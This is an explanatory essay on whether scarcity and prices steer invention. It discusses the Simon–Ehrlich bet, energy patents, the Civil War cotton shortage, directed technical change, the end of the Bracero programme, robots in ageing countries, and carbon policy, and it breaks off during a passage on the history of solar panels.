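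The result also depended heavily on the dates. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year span from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The decade of the actual bet was among Ehrlich's 15 worst, and 1998 to 2008 was his best. Human Progress responded by measuring prices in hours of work instead of dollars, and then by leaving out years when the United States was at war, because the original contract cancelled the bet in that case.

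| Analysis | How it measures prices | Share of bets Simon wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for inflation, 99 ten-year spans | 38.4% |
| Our World in Data | Adjusted for inflation, each metal separately by calendar decade | About half |
| Human Progress | Hours of work, 110 ten-year spans | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | Hours of work, 73 ten-year spans | 69.9% |

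Measuring prices in hours of work favours Simon almost automatically. Human Progress calculates that an hour of manual work bought nearly eight times as much of the basket in 2019 as in 1900, but mostly because hourly pay rose so much. Anything whose price only kept up with inflation would show a similar gain. Kiel and colleagues' 99 spans also overlap, so they provide only about ten separate decades of evidence.

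Over ten years, then, the odds of winning the bet are close to even for either side. The long record favors Simon more, because prices stayed roughly level while production rose enormously. But economists can't tell from level prices whether scarcity caused the inventions that helped keep them level or those inventions would have come anyway. To find out, they have to look at what inventors did when prices changed.

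### Do inventors follow prices?

The British economist John Hicks proposed in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, people invent ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. They can test this claim about the direction of invention with patents, because patent offices sort them by subject and record when inventors applied.

*Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) uses American patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes the oil crises. Popp tracked technologies such as solar energy, fuel cells and waste heat recovery, and measured each one's share of all successful domestic applications so that a general rise or fall in patenting would cancel out. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003), which summarises the results, gives a long-run elasticity of 0.354, meaning that a 10% rise in energy prices eventually raises energy patenting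 by about 3.5%. More than half of the increase comes within five years.

Some fields moved much faster than this average. Americans applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. Popp suggests in his 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* that many early patents on new energy sources came from existing ideas that became worth selling once oil was expensive. If so, the shortage affected when the technologies appeared more than what they were.

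Popp also measured how useful existing knowledge was to inventors by counting how often later patents cited those from each earlier year. Where recent patents had been useful, inventors produced more. But in most fields newer patents attracted fewer citations, which suggests that the easier improvements had already been made. High prices can draw researchers to a problem but can't supply the knowledge needed to solve it, so this decline helps explain why energy patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. In the draft, changes in the usefulness of existing knowledge moved patenting by 6.8% in an average year, and changes in price moved it by 3.4%. Popp later lowered his estimate of the price effect.

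Other evidence broadly agrees on the size of the effect. Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years and found that they produced 3.4% more green inventions when energy prices had been 10% higher over the previous five years. *Fueling the innovative process* describes weaker evidence from a study of air conditioners and water heaters in Sears catalogues from 1958 to 1993, which found that energy prices had little effect on overall technical progress. Sellers did offer more of the efficient models, but manufacturers already knew how to make them.

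### Cotton from India

Energy prices and inventions can influence each other, and both can respond to government research spending. A cleaner test of whether shortages spur invention needs a sudden shortage that inventors did not help cause. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used the cotton shortage during the American Civil War. In 1860 Britain got 77% of its cotton from the United States and 17% from India. When the North blockaded Southern ports in 1861, British mills had to turn to Indian cotton, which was dirtier and had shorter fibres and small seeds that clung to them. The machines that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut the Indian fibres to pieces.

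Hanlon compared patents on three kinds of machine that dealt with these problems with patents on 19 other kinds used to prepare and spin cotton. Before the war, there were about 4–6% as many patents on the three kinds as on the others. The figure rose above 15% during the war and was back to 6% by 1867. In his regression, patents on the three kinds for Indian cotton roughly triple relative to the rest. To check whether this could be chance, he repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three machine types, and almost none showed so large a rise.

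The patents led to working machines. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer that appears to have made no cotton gins before the war, introduced four gin designs in about four years. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of their Indian cotton in 1862 and between 15.5% and 17.9% by 1866–68. Indian cotton also regained its pre-war price relative to American cotton, even though there was far more of it. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful but stayed relatively cheap, probably because too little of either reached Britain for anyone to design machines for it.

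This is strong evidence that a shortage can redirect invention, though not quite in the direction Hicks proposed. When American cotton became expensive, inventors responded mainly by making the more plentiful substitute usable, rather than by finding ways to use less American cotton. The direction of invention depends on how easily one input can replace another, as Daron Acemoglu's later theory of directed technical change sets out precisely. The shortage could in principle have led to better wool or linen machinery, or to thriftier use of American cotton, so knowing what was scarce would not have been enough to predict what people invented.

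Many in Britain believed that the South could not grow as much cotton without slavery, so they expected the shortage to outlast the war. Inventors would have had much less reason to design new machines if they had thought the old supply would return within months.

### Which inventors respond?

Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, tracked individual inventors instead of counting patents by field. They identified 873,256 inventors with energy patents in rich countries and examined what those inventors did when natural gas became more expensive, which makes wind, solar and nuclear power more competitive. Gas is hard to ship, so its price differs between countries. For example, after American firms learned to extract gas from shale, gas became much cheaper in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere.

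A 10% rise in the gas price led inventors who already worked on clean electricity to produce about 5% more clean inventions. Inventors with no earlier patents also responded, though they added less to the total, and inventors from outside the energy field showed no clear response. Dugoua and Gerarden estimate that if the gas price rose by 54% and stayed there for ten years, clean patenting would rise by 26%, and existing clean inventors would supply 71% of the increase.

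Yet inventors already working on clean energy produced only 46% of clean inventions over the period studied. The rest came from newcomers to the field, and prices did much less to bring them in. Most energy inventors specialise, and only 10% worked on both clean and fuel-burning technologies. So a shortage mainly leads to more work by people who have already trained for the problem. Their number depends partly on what universities taught and what governments and firms funded years earlier.

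### Resources that nobody owns

The mine owner in Hotelling's model leaves copper in the ground because it will still be there next year, but a crew that leaves a fish in the open sea leaves it for another boat to catch. Each crew therefore has a reason to catch what it can now, even when all of them would earn more by letting the stock recover. When fish become scarce and expensive, inventors respond, but a better sonar or a larger net pays as well as a fish farm does, and it makes the shortage worse by helping crews catch the remaining fish faster.

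The atmosphere is a harder case because it has no price. Where the law lets a power station emit carbon dioxide without charge, its owner saves no money by emitting less, so an engineer who invents a way to cut emissions has no one to sell it to. The air's capacity to absorb the gas can run out without any rise in price that would alert people to the shortage or reward them for solving it. Governments can create the missing price with a carbon tax.

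Ehrlich made a similar point when he played down his loss. The Daily Omnivore quotes him as replying that he was most worried about "the declining capacity of our planet to buffer itself against human impacts." In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets, including ones on ocean fish catches, firewood, fertile cropland per person and deaths from AIDS. Simon refused. He wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, and compared the offer to betting on the condition of a running track instead of the runners' times.

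Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak worked out who would have won in *Care to Wager Again?*. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, they found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 bets after ten years and Simon one, with three unclear. On more recent data the score was nine to three. This is less impressive than it sounds because some of the bets were very safe, such as the one on cropland per person, which is likely to fall whenever population grows. Simon would have won nearly everything on the measures he preferred. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 72.6 in 2018, and people ate more fish because farmed fish more than made up for the wild catch.

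Both men could be right, because they were measuring different things. People can live longer while wild fish stocks shrink, at least for a time. Fish farming is the kind of substitute Simon expected, and farmed fish have owners. Simon thought governments often caused environmental problems by failing to secure property rights, so he expected scarcity to produce solutions only under some rules.

Metal prices are also a less reliable measure of scarcity when environmental damage has no price. A critic in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus's Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* accepts that Simon won his bet but argues that metal prices reflect investors' beliefs more than physical scarcity, and that they depend on whether mining companies pay for the damage they do. If a company pays nothing for poisoning a river, the price of its copper can fall even as clean water becomes scarcer.

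### Delay and the Jevons effect

Even when high prices spur invention, it may arrive too late for the people who need it. During the American Civil War, Lancashire's textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Patents on new cotton gins did not peak until 1863 and 1864, two to three years into the war. In energy the delay is longer, because firms seldom scrap a power station or a furnace as soon as a better one exists. Popp estimates that new inventions account for only about a third of the drop in energy use soon after a price rise. The rest comes from firms adjusting with existing technology, for example by using more labour or equipment and less fuel. Popp (1998) found that the savings from invention overtake these adjustments in the long run, because later inventors build on earlier ones.

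Inventions that save a resource can also increase its use, as the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued about coal in 1865. He reported that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Efficient furnaces made iron cheaper, so people bought much more of it.

Whether greater efficiency reduces total fuel use depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. Suppose a new engine does the same work with half the coal, and coal is its only cost, so the price of the work halves. If demand for work has an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 1.41 times as much and coal use falls by 29% instead of 50%. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.83 times as much and coal use rises by 41%. Jevons's Scottish figures don't isolate this effect, because railways and a growing population would have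 raised the demand for iron anyway. As a market matures, demand usually becomes less responsive to price. For example, people whose houses are already warm won't double their heating when they get a boiler that is twice as efficient.

Using more of a resource that someone owns is not necessarily a failure. If more efficient furnaces lead people to burn more coal, they also get more iron, and if coal runs short, its price rises again and limits its use. The atmosphere has no such check, so an efficiency gain that raises total coal burning adds to the damage.

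### How far scarcity directs invention

Prices clearly influence what people invent, but the effect is moderate. Taken literally, Popp's elasticity implies that a permanent doubling of energy prices would raise energy patenting by about 28%. Dugoua and Gerarden's figure for existing clean inventors implies about 40%. With effects of that size, other influences can matter a lot too, including what is already known and who has the training to build on it. The cotton mills responded much more strongly, but they had lost most of their main raw material almost at once and had a usable substitute.

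Scarcity also depends partly on law. For years, American regulations required most new coal-fired power stations to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke using devices called scrubbers. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, since nobody gained from exceeding 90%. The 1990 Clean Air Act instead limited total emissions, let companies trade permits and left them to choose their own method. Some switched to low-sulphur coal. Inventors produced fewer scrubber patents than before, but the new designs removed more sulphur, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

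Sulphur in the air had always been harmful, but inventors worked on removing more of it only after Congress had made each extra ton removed worth money to a power company. A determinist can fairly reply that Congress was responding to a real problem, but an earlier, different rule for the same problem had led inventors to develop a different kind of scrubber.

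## How do wages and market size decide what gets invented?

In 1960 the economist W. E. G. Salter objected to Hicks's idea that people invent ways to save whatever has become expensive. He argued that firms want to cut total costs, and gain as much from saving £100 of coal as from saving £100 of wages, so they have no special reason to look for labour-saving inventions when wages rise.

Higher wages raise the value of saving a tenth of a firm's labour only if they raise its total wage bill. Suppose a mill pays 100 workers £10 a day each. Its wage bill is £1,000 a day, so a machine that saves a tenth of the labour is worth £100 a day. If the wage rises to £12 and the mill keeps 90 workers, the bill rises to £1,080 and the machine is worth £108. But if the mill can easily do without workers and keeps only 70, the bill falls to £840 and the machine is worth £84.

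### Price and market size

Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002) gives a theory of which inputs inventors choose to work on. In it, inventors are separate from the firms that use their machines. An inventor pays once to develop a machine and then sells copies to every firm that can use it, so she chooses the machine that will earn the most across the whole market.

Suppose there are two kinds of worker, graduates (Z) and non-graduates (L), and each machine suits only one of them. The profit from inventing for graduates, relative to the profit from inventing for non-graduates, is

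relative profit = (pZ / pL)^(1/β) × (Z / L)

Here pZ is the price of the goods graduates make, pL is the price of the goods non-graduates make, and β is the share of the income from each good that goes to its workers. The first part of the formula is the price effect. If graduates are scarce, their goods are expensive, so a machine that helps make them earns more. The second part is the market-size effect. If there are many graduates, the inventor can sell more copies of the machine.

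The two effects work in opposite directions, because having more graduates creates more users for a machine but also makes graduates' goods cheaper. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 2, employers respond to a 1% fall in graduates' relative wage by using about 2% more graduates relative to other workers. The table shows each figure as a multiple of its old value after the number of graduates doubles, with the number of other workers unchanged and β equal to two-thirds.

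| Elasticity of substitution | Relative price of graduates' goods | Price effect | Market-size effect | Relative profit from inventing for graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 2 | 1.41 |

In general, relative profit changes in proportion to (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ). With existing technology, the total pay of graduates relative to that of other workers changes by the same factor, so inventors respond to total spending, as in the mill example.

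Hicks is therefore right when the elasticity is below 1. Inventors then work on machines that let scarce workers produce more, and employers need fewer of those workers as a result. When the elasticity is above 1, inventors work on machines for whichever group is more plentiful. This fits the Lancashire cotton shortage, when inventors worked on machines for the more plentiful Indian cotton.

In the simplest version of the theory, an elasticity above 2 means that a group of workers can become better paid because there are more of them. Suppose the elasticity is 3 and the number of graduates doubles. At first, their wage falls by about 21% relative to that of other workers, but inventors then develop so many machines for graduates that their relative wage ends up at twice its original level. So when a country decides how many people to send to university, it may also, without intending to,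 be deciding what its inventors will work on.

### When scarce labour speeds invention up

The theory so far concerns the direction of invention, but economic historians have also argued that expensive labour makes invention faster overall. H. J. Habakkuk claimed in 1962 that technology advanced more quickly in nineteenth-century America than in Britain because a shortage of workers forced American manufacturers to mechanise. Most standard growth models imply the opposite, because fewer workers means fewer people to use a new technology.

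*When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (Acemoglu, 2010) shows that scarce labour encourages invention if new technology lowers the marginal product of labour, meaning the extra output from one more worker, and discourages invention if new technology raises it.

For example, suppose a field has 100 tonnes of tomatoes, and each picker can harvest one tonne before the crop rots. A better basket lets each picker harvest 10% more, which adds 5 tonnes with 50 pickers but only 2.5 with 25. The basket makes each picker more productive, so it is worth less when pickers are scarce. Now suppose someone invents a machine that can harvest 60 tonnes by itself. With 100 pickers, it adds nothing, because they can already harvest the whole field. With 50 pickers, it adds 50 tonnes, and an extra picker would then have nothing left to pick. The machine replaces pickers, so it is worth more when they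 are scarce.

In the general argument, let Y be output, L labour and θ the level of technology. If better technology lowers the marginal product of labour, then ∂²Y/∂L∂θ is negative. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, each additional worker also lowers the gain from better technology, so having fewer workers raises it.

Acemoglu points out that wages have risen over the long run mainly because of technical change, which suggests that technology has usually made workers more productive rather than replacing them. But he accepts that Habakkuk could still be right that scarce labour encouraged invention in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. He also says it could speed up invention in some industries while slowing it in others.

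### After the braceros left

The Johnson administration created a sudden shortage of farm workers when it ended the Bracero programme on 31 December 1964. From 1942, the programme had brought Mexicans to the United States on temporary contracts, many of them to harvest crops. At its height, it supplied almost half a million workers a year. President Kennedy had said it was harming the wages and employment of American farm workers, and in 1962 his administration sharply raised the pay that farmers had to offer the Mexican workers.

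Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether American farm workers gained when the bracero program ended. They calculated that in a state where braceros had made up 30% of seasonal farm workers, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers had changed nothing about how they farmed, and by about 3% if they had only bought more equipment of the kind they already used. But in the states that had relied most on braceros, wages rose no faster than elsewhere, and farmers didn't hire noticeably more Americans.

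Farmers used machines instead where they could. Tomato harvesters had been on sale since the late 1950s and roughly doubled what each worker could harvest, but few Californian farmers had bought one. They adopted them very quickly once the braceros had gone. Farmers in Ohio, which the change did not affect, did not adopt them as quickly. No comparable machine existed for lettuce, strawberries, asparagus and several other crops. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops and found large, lasting falls in production in the affected states for five of them.

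Votes in Congress are evidence against the idea that farmers stopped defending the programme because machines had made it unnecessary. Support collapsed only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros.

In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) tested whether losing workers led to new inventions, and not only to purchases of existing machines, by searching the text of American patents on harvesting and mowing for the names of 16 crops. Foreigners, nearly all of them Mexican, had made up 55% of seasonal workers on lettuce farms but only 2% on tobacco farms. After the programme that admitted Mexican workers ended, each extra percentage point in a crop's earlier foreign share led to 3.3% more patents for that crop. The average crop had received about four patents a year, and a crop whose foreign share was one standard deviation higher, or about 16 points,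 gained nearly three more.

Patenting rose within three or four years and stayed high for at least 15. San takes the quick rise as a sign that some inventions were nearly ready and needed only a push, like many of the solar patents of the 1970s. But the shortage seems to have done more than bring forward inventions that were already coming, since patenting would then have fallen back later.

Crops whose growers had employed few foreigners saw almost no change in patenting. This makes it unlikely that inventors had switched from those crops to the affected ones, although they may have switched from work outside farming. With only 16 crops, those with many Mexican workers may also have differed in some other way. To check this, San predicted each crop's reliance on Mexicans from how far from the border farmers grew it and how many people of Mexican origin had lived nearby in 1940. The estimated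 effect was then larger, at 4.5% per percentage point.

San also compared farm tasks, which tests Acemoglu's result. Inventors should respond most to a labour shortage where a new machine is most likely to replace workers, probably in the tasks that take the most hours.

| Task | Average share of labour hours | Change in patents for each extra point of foreign workers |
|---|---|---|
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5% |
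| Cultivating | 26% | +0.9% |
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% |

Only the figure for harvesting is clearly different from zero. So the shortage led farm inventors to work on replacing pickers, but did not make the inventors more productive in general.

The new machines did not leave farmers better off. Farmland in the counties that had relied most on braceros lost value relative to farmland in other counties in the states that had used them, and it had not recovered by 1982. Economists should expect this if farmers had already been using the methods that suited them best, because a labor shortage can then push them to a different method but not to a more profitable one.

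### Ageing countries and robots

An aging population also creates a shortage of workers, but more slowly. Middle-aged and younger workers do most of the manual work in factories, so when a country has fewer of them relative to older workers, their wages rise and robots become a better investment.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, compared ageing with the adoption of industrial robots in 60 countries. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 or over to people aged 21 to 55. They used forecasts for the later years because a robot lasts about 12 years and its buyer has to look ahead. They measured adoption as the growth in robots per thousand workers from 1993 to 2014. Ageing alone accounted for 35% of the variation in adoption between countries.

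Robots could also affect ageing, by attracting young immigrants or driving them away. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore repeated the analysis using ageing predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, before most countries had many robots, and found a slightly larger effect on robot use. Ageing before 1990 did not predict which countries bought robots later, which makes it less likely that ageing countries simply had a lasting preference for machines.

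The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In 2014 Germany had 17.1 robots per thousand industrial workers and the United States had 8.4. According to the main published estimate, the gap in robot adoption would be half as large if Americans were ageing as fast as Germans. In an earlier draft of *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) estimated that the gap would shrink by only a quarter. When they gave more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors, ageing explained about 80% of the gap.

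Ageing goes with more invention in robotics as well as more buying of robots. Across 69 countries with robot patents, ageing also accounted for 35% of the variation in robotics patents as a share of all patents. If a country's age ratio rose by 20 percentage points more than another's, roughly the difference between Germany and the United States, its robotics share was about 24% higher. Patents on computers, nanotechnology and drugs showed no such increase, so ageing countries were not just becoming more inventive in general.

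The pattern also appears within the United States, where national laws and institutions are the same everywhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the mainland into 722 areas within which people commute to work. They had no count of the robots in each area, so they looked for firms that install and program robots. About 20% of areas had such a firm. An area whose age ratio had risen by 10 percentage points more was about 6 percentage points more likely to have one.

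These results give some support to the view that no one controls technology. Couples deciding whether to have children in the 1950s influenced how many robots factories used in 2014, without intending to. The effects also cross borders. Factories around the world installed about 381,000 robots in 2017, and more than 80% of them came from Germany and Japan. A country with plenty of young workers can therefore end up using machines that other countries developed because they had too few. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation never lowers wages in a country that automates because of its own ageing, but it can lower them in a country that imports the technology.

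Governments have some influence over the number of workers, however, because they decide how many immigrants to admit and when people can draw a pension. The American government changed what farm inventors worked on by ending a labour agreement with Mexico.

### More patients, more drugs

Researchers can study the effect of market size more directly in medicine. A company has to pay for much the same trials whether a million people or ten million will take a drug, so having more patients makes research more profitable. The number of patients also often changes for reasons unrelated to research. For example, as the large generation born after the Second World War grew older, the American market shrank for drugs that young people take and grew for drugs that middle-aged people take.

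*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) used these shifts, along with data on how much people of each age spent on each category of drug, to estimate how the potential market for each category changed as the population aged. A 1% larger market led to roughly 4% more new drugs, not counting copies of existing ones. Later estimates are far smaller. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon, Scott Morton and colleagues, 2015) found that a 1% larger expected market led to only 0.23% more new drugs. For a market that grew by 10%, the first estimate implies about 46% more new drugs and the second about 2% more.

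Both estimates imply that a larger market leads to more new medicines, but they differ greatly on how many more someone could get by enlarging it. The smaller estimate seems more believable. A 10% rise in revenue can pay for about 10% more research, and it would be odd if that research produced four or five times as many extra drugs as the money could support.

The market here consists of people who can pay, or whose insurers or governments will, so a disease that kills many poor people can have a small market. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite the economist Amy Finkelstein's finding that companies began more trials of new vaccines after public policies increased vaccination. The policies had made vaccine sales more certain, although the diseases were no more dangerous than before.

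### Why was the Industrial Revolution British?

The economic historian Robert Allen uses these ideas to explain the Industrial Revolution. In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), he argues that eighteenth-century Britain had unusually high wages and unusually cheap coal, so replacing workers with machines and fuel was profitable there and hardly anywhere else.

Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Arkwright's water frame and carding machine greatly reduced the labour needed to make cotton yarn. Acemoglu recounts that they spread quickly in Britain but much more slowly in France and India, where there was less to gain from saving labour. Allen calculated that a jenny earned its buyer about 38% a year in Britain but only 2.5% in France, and that it lost money in India. He gives cheap coal a similar role in the development of steam power. Early steam engines burned so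 much fuel that they made sense mainly at coal mines, where they pumped out water. As engineers gradually reduced the engines' fuel use, people who paid more for coal could use them too.

If Allen is right, people in other countries could have known how to build a jenny and still had no reason to, so we don't need to suppose that the British were cleverer than the French. Acemoglu gives a similar case from China, where people had an advanced spinning wheel for hemp in the fourteenth century. The historian Mark Elvin suggests that they later abandoned it, and never adapted it for cotton, because labour was so cheap.

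Critics have attacked the wage figures, many of which come from the accounts of large building projects in London. Judy Stephenson, in *'Real' Wages?* (2018), showed that these accounts often record what a contractor charged for a man's work, not what he paid the man. She estimated that actual wages were 20–30% lower. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019), Humphries and Schneider collected evidence on the earnings of hand spinners, whose industry matters most for the thesis. Most spinners were women and children, their pay was low, and it did not rise much before the jenny and the water frame arrived. Allen defended his higher figures in a 2020 reply, and the dispute continues.

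Spinning could attract inventors even if spinners were poorly paid. Each weaver needed yarn from several spinners, so manufacturers spent a lot on spinning, and inventors respond to total spending. But French weavers needed just as much yarn. Without a clear difference in wages between Britain and France, Allen's argument can explain why inventors worked on spinning, but not why they did so in Britain.

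Another objection would apply even if British wages were as high as Allen thinks. *Precocious Albion* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2014) argues that British workers were better fed and more skilled than French ones, and so got more done. An employer who pays twice as much for twice the work has no extra reason to buy a machine. If that accounts for most of the difference in pay, high wages were a sign of Britain's advantages rather than the cause of its inventions.

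Evidence from American farms and from robots shows that expensive labour can lead people to invent machines that replace it, which is the mechanism Allen proposes. Whether it operated in Lancashire in the 1760s depends on what spinners earned, and historians still disagree about that.

### One set of incentives, several possible inventions

The modern studies all compare crops, countries or groups of patients for which the incentives to invent differed, and find that inventors tended to go where profits had grown. This is good evidence that incentives strongly influence what gets invented.

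A determinist must also claim that any given set of incentives leads to only one result. Comparing different incentives can't test this, so researchers would have to find inventors who faced the same incentives without knowing of each other's work, and see whether they came up with the same things.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the same incentives can have different results. Automation can lower wages by taking over workers' tasks, or raise them by making the whole economy more productive. If it raises them enough, each industry that automates makes labour more expensive for the others, which gives them a reason to automate as well. An economy can then settle either at low wages with few robots or at high wages with many. Two countries with the same birth rates and costs of invention could therefore end up with different wages and numbers of robots.

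The statistics also leave out many of the choices that inventors made. San's figures show that inventors took out many more harvesting patents after 1964, but not whether the new machines all worked in much the same way or whether a different design would have served farmers just as well.

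## Can governments change the direction of invention by changing the incentives?

If inventors follow profit, governments should be able to steer them by changing which inventions are profitable. A determinist can reply that governments move inventors only slightly, or only for as long as the money lasts. Economists have tested this mostly in the energy sector.

### Clean and dirty machines

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that can run on a dirty input, such as coal power, or a clean one, such as solar power. Each scientist chooses which kind of machine to work on. If she succeeds, she improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profit until her patent expires. The profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

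relative profit = (pC / pD)^(1/β) × (LC / LD) × (AC / AD)

Here p is the price of each input, L the number of workers who make it, A the level of its technology and β the workers' share of income. The first two terms are the price effect and the market-size effect. The third arises because scientists build on existing technology, and a 2% improvement is worth more on a good machine than on a poor one.

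Prices and employment themselves depend on technology. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, work this out. If scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field, and leaving out a small correction, the formula reduces to

relative profit = (AC / AD)^(β(ε − 1))

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between the clean and dirty inputs. When ε is above 1, the technology that is ahead attracts more research and pulls further ahead.

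Suppose ε is 3, β is two-thirds and dirty technology is twice as advanced as clean. Clean research then earns only 40% as much as dirty research, so nobody does it and the gap widens. A subsidy that multiplies the profit from clean research by a little over 2.5 moves every scientist into clean research. If clean technology then improves by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still, it catches up in 35 years. After that the government can end the subsidy, because clean research has become more profitable than dirty research.

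The longer the government waits, the larger the subsidy has to be and the longer clean technology takes to catch up. If the government delays for ten years while dirty technology improves by 2% a year, the subsidy has to multiply profits by about 3.3, and catching up takes 45 years instead of 35. Growth is slow during the catch-up because scientists are working on the less productive technology.

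Whether a temporary subsidy is enough depends on ε. With β at two-thirds, the cases are these:

| Elasticity between clean and dirty inputs | Effect of a temporary subsidy | What prevents an environmental disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | No lasting effect on research | Only an end to economic growth |
| 1 to 1.5 | Research moves for good, but dirty production keeps growing | Permanent regulation |
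| Above 1.5 | Research moves for good, and dirty production stops growing | A temporary subsidy, if the environment can survive the transition |

In the middle case, better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, which makes machines cheaper for dirty producers too. Those producers expand even though nobody is improving dirty technology.

Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite estimates of the elasticity of 2 to 3 for energy in general and more than 3 for electricity, well above the threshold of 1.5. But when they extend the model so that pollution comes from the machines that burn fuel, the threshold rises to 2.5, the middle of the range for energy in general. The elasticity can also change. Acemoglu and colleagues expect renewable power to replace fossil power easily if people can store and transport it efficiently, which depends on other inventions.

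A carbon tax also pushes scientists towards clean research, but Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a research subsidy as well. If the world is going to give up fossil fuels, an improvement to a gas turbine does most of its good soon, when its inventor can still profit from it, while an improvement to a solar panel mostly helps later inventors, who build on it without paying for it. Patent citations fit this account. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a study of 1.3 million patents in which low-carbon technologies contributed about 40% more to later inventions than high-carbon ones.

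### Fuel taxes and car engines

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, looked for these effects among carmakers and their suppliers. To leave out minor inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States. Between 1978 and 2005, 3,423 companies and individuals produced 6,419 such patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles and 18,652 on combustion engines.

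Countries tax fuel at very different rates, and each carmaker sells in its own mix of countries. A higher American fuel tax matters more to General Motors than to Toyota, which sells more in Japan. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, giving most weight to the countries where it had patented most in earlier years. They could then compare firms in the same year, so a worldwide recession or a general surge in patenting could not produce the result.

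Dechezleprêtre and Hémous estimate that a 10% higher fuel price led to about 10% more clean patents and 5% fewer dirty ones. The increase in clean patents is nearly three times what Popp found for energy technologies in general. If both effects held for much larger price increases, doubling fuel prices would raise the number of clean patents from about a third of the number of dirty patents to almost as many.

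The dirty category includes inventions that make combustion engines burn less fuel. When fuel prices were 10% higher, patents on these inventions rose by at most 3%, and *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (Hémous, 2024) notes that the increase could be due to chance. Patents on other combustion technology fell by about 8%. So expensive fuel did more to draw inventors away from combustion engines than to make them improve the engines' fuel efficiency.

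Firms also tended to keep patenting the kind of technology they had patented before, whether clean technology or combustion engines. Inventors tended to follow other firms in the countries where they worked. In Aghion and colleagues' simulations, these tendencies widen the gap between dirty and clean knowledge if fuel prices stay as they are. But they also mean that a smaller rise in fuel prices is enough for clean technology to catch up, because each clean patent makes the next more likely.

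Countries that bought oil on the same world market chose very different fuel taxes, and the results hold when Aghion and colleagues use taxes alone instead of prices. This is evidence against the determinist view that governments were only passing on the scarcity of oil. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a later study which found that drivers' stronger concern for the environment, together with fiercer competition, changed carmakers' inventions over about a decade as much as a 40% rise in fuel prices would have.

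The study measures patents rather than car sales, and its data end before electric cars sold in large numbers. It counts hybrids as clean, although most of them burn petrol. It is good evidence that taxes redirect research, but weaker evidence about what people drove.

### Carbon permits, refrigerants and shale gas

The European Union started a carbon market in 2005 and, to limit administrative costs, included only large plants, such as steelworks that could produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. Two companies of the same size could therefore face different rules if one had bigger plants. Calel and Dechezleprêtre compared such companies and found that the market increased low-carbon patenting. The size of the increase is less certain. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous put it at 30% among the regulated companies in the comparison, while Hémous gives 10% in his later lecture.

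The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had a much larger effect. Eugenie Dugoua found that patents on substitutes rose by 400% relative to patents on similar chemicals. The first version of the agreement was modest, but the new substitutes made it cheaper to comply, which allowed governments to agree to stricter limits later.

Incentives can also shift invention towards fossil fuels without anyone intending it. After shale gas lowered American gas prices, power companies burned less coal and emissions fell. But inventors then had more to gain from improving gas-fired power stations, and from about 2011 green patents in electricity fell sharply relative to fossil-fuel patents. In a model that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe, the shale gas boom eventually raises emissions for this reason, unless governments increase their support for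 clean research.

### Who paid for cheap solar panels?

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, built the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The cells were far too expensive for ordinary electricity, but from 1958 the American government bought them for satellites, where weight mattered more than price. After the 1973 oil crisis, the government paid for research into panels for use on the ground and bought them in batches, each to a stricter specification than the last.

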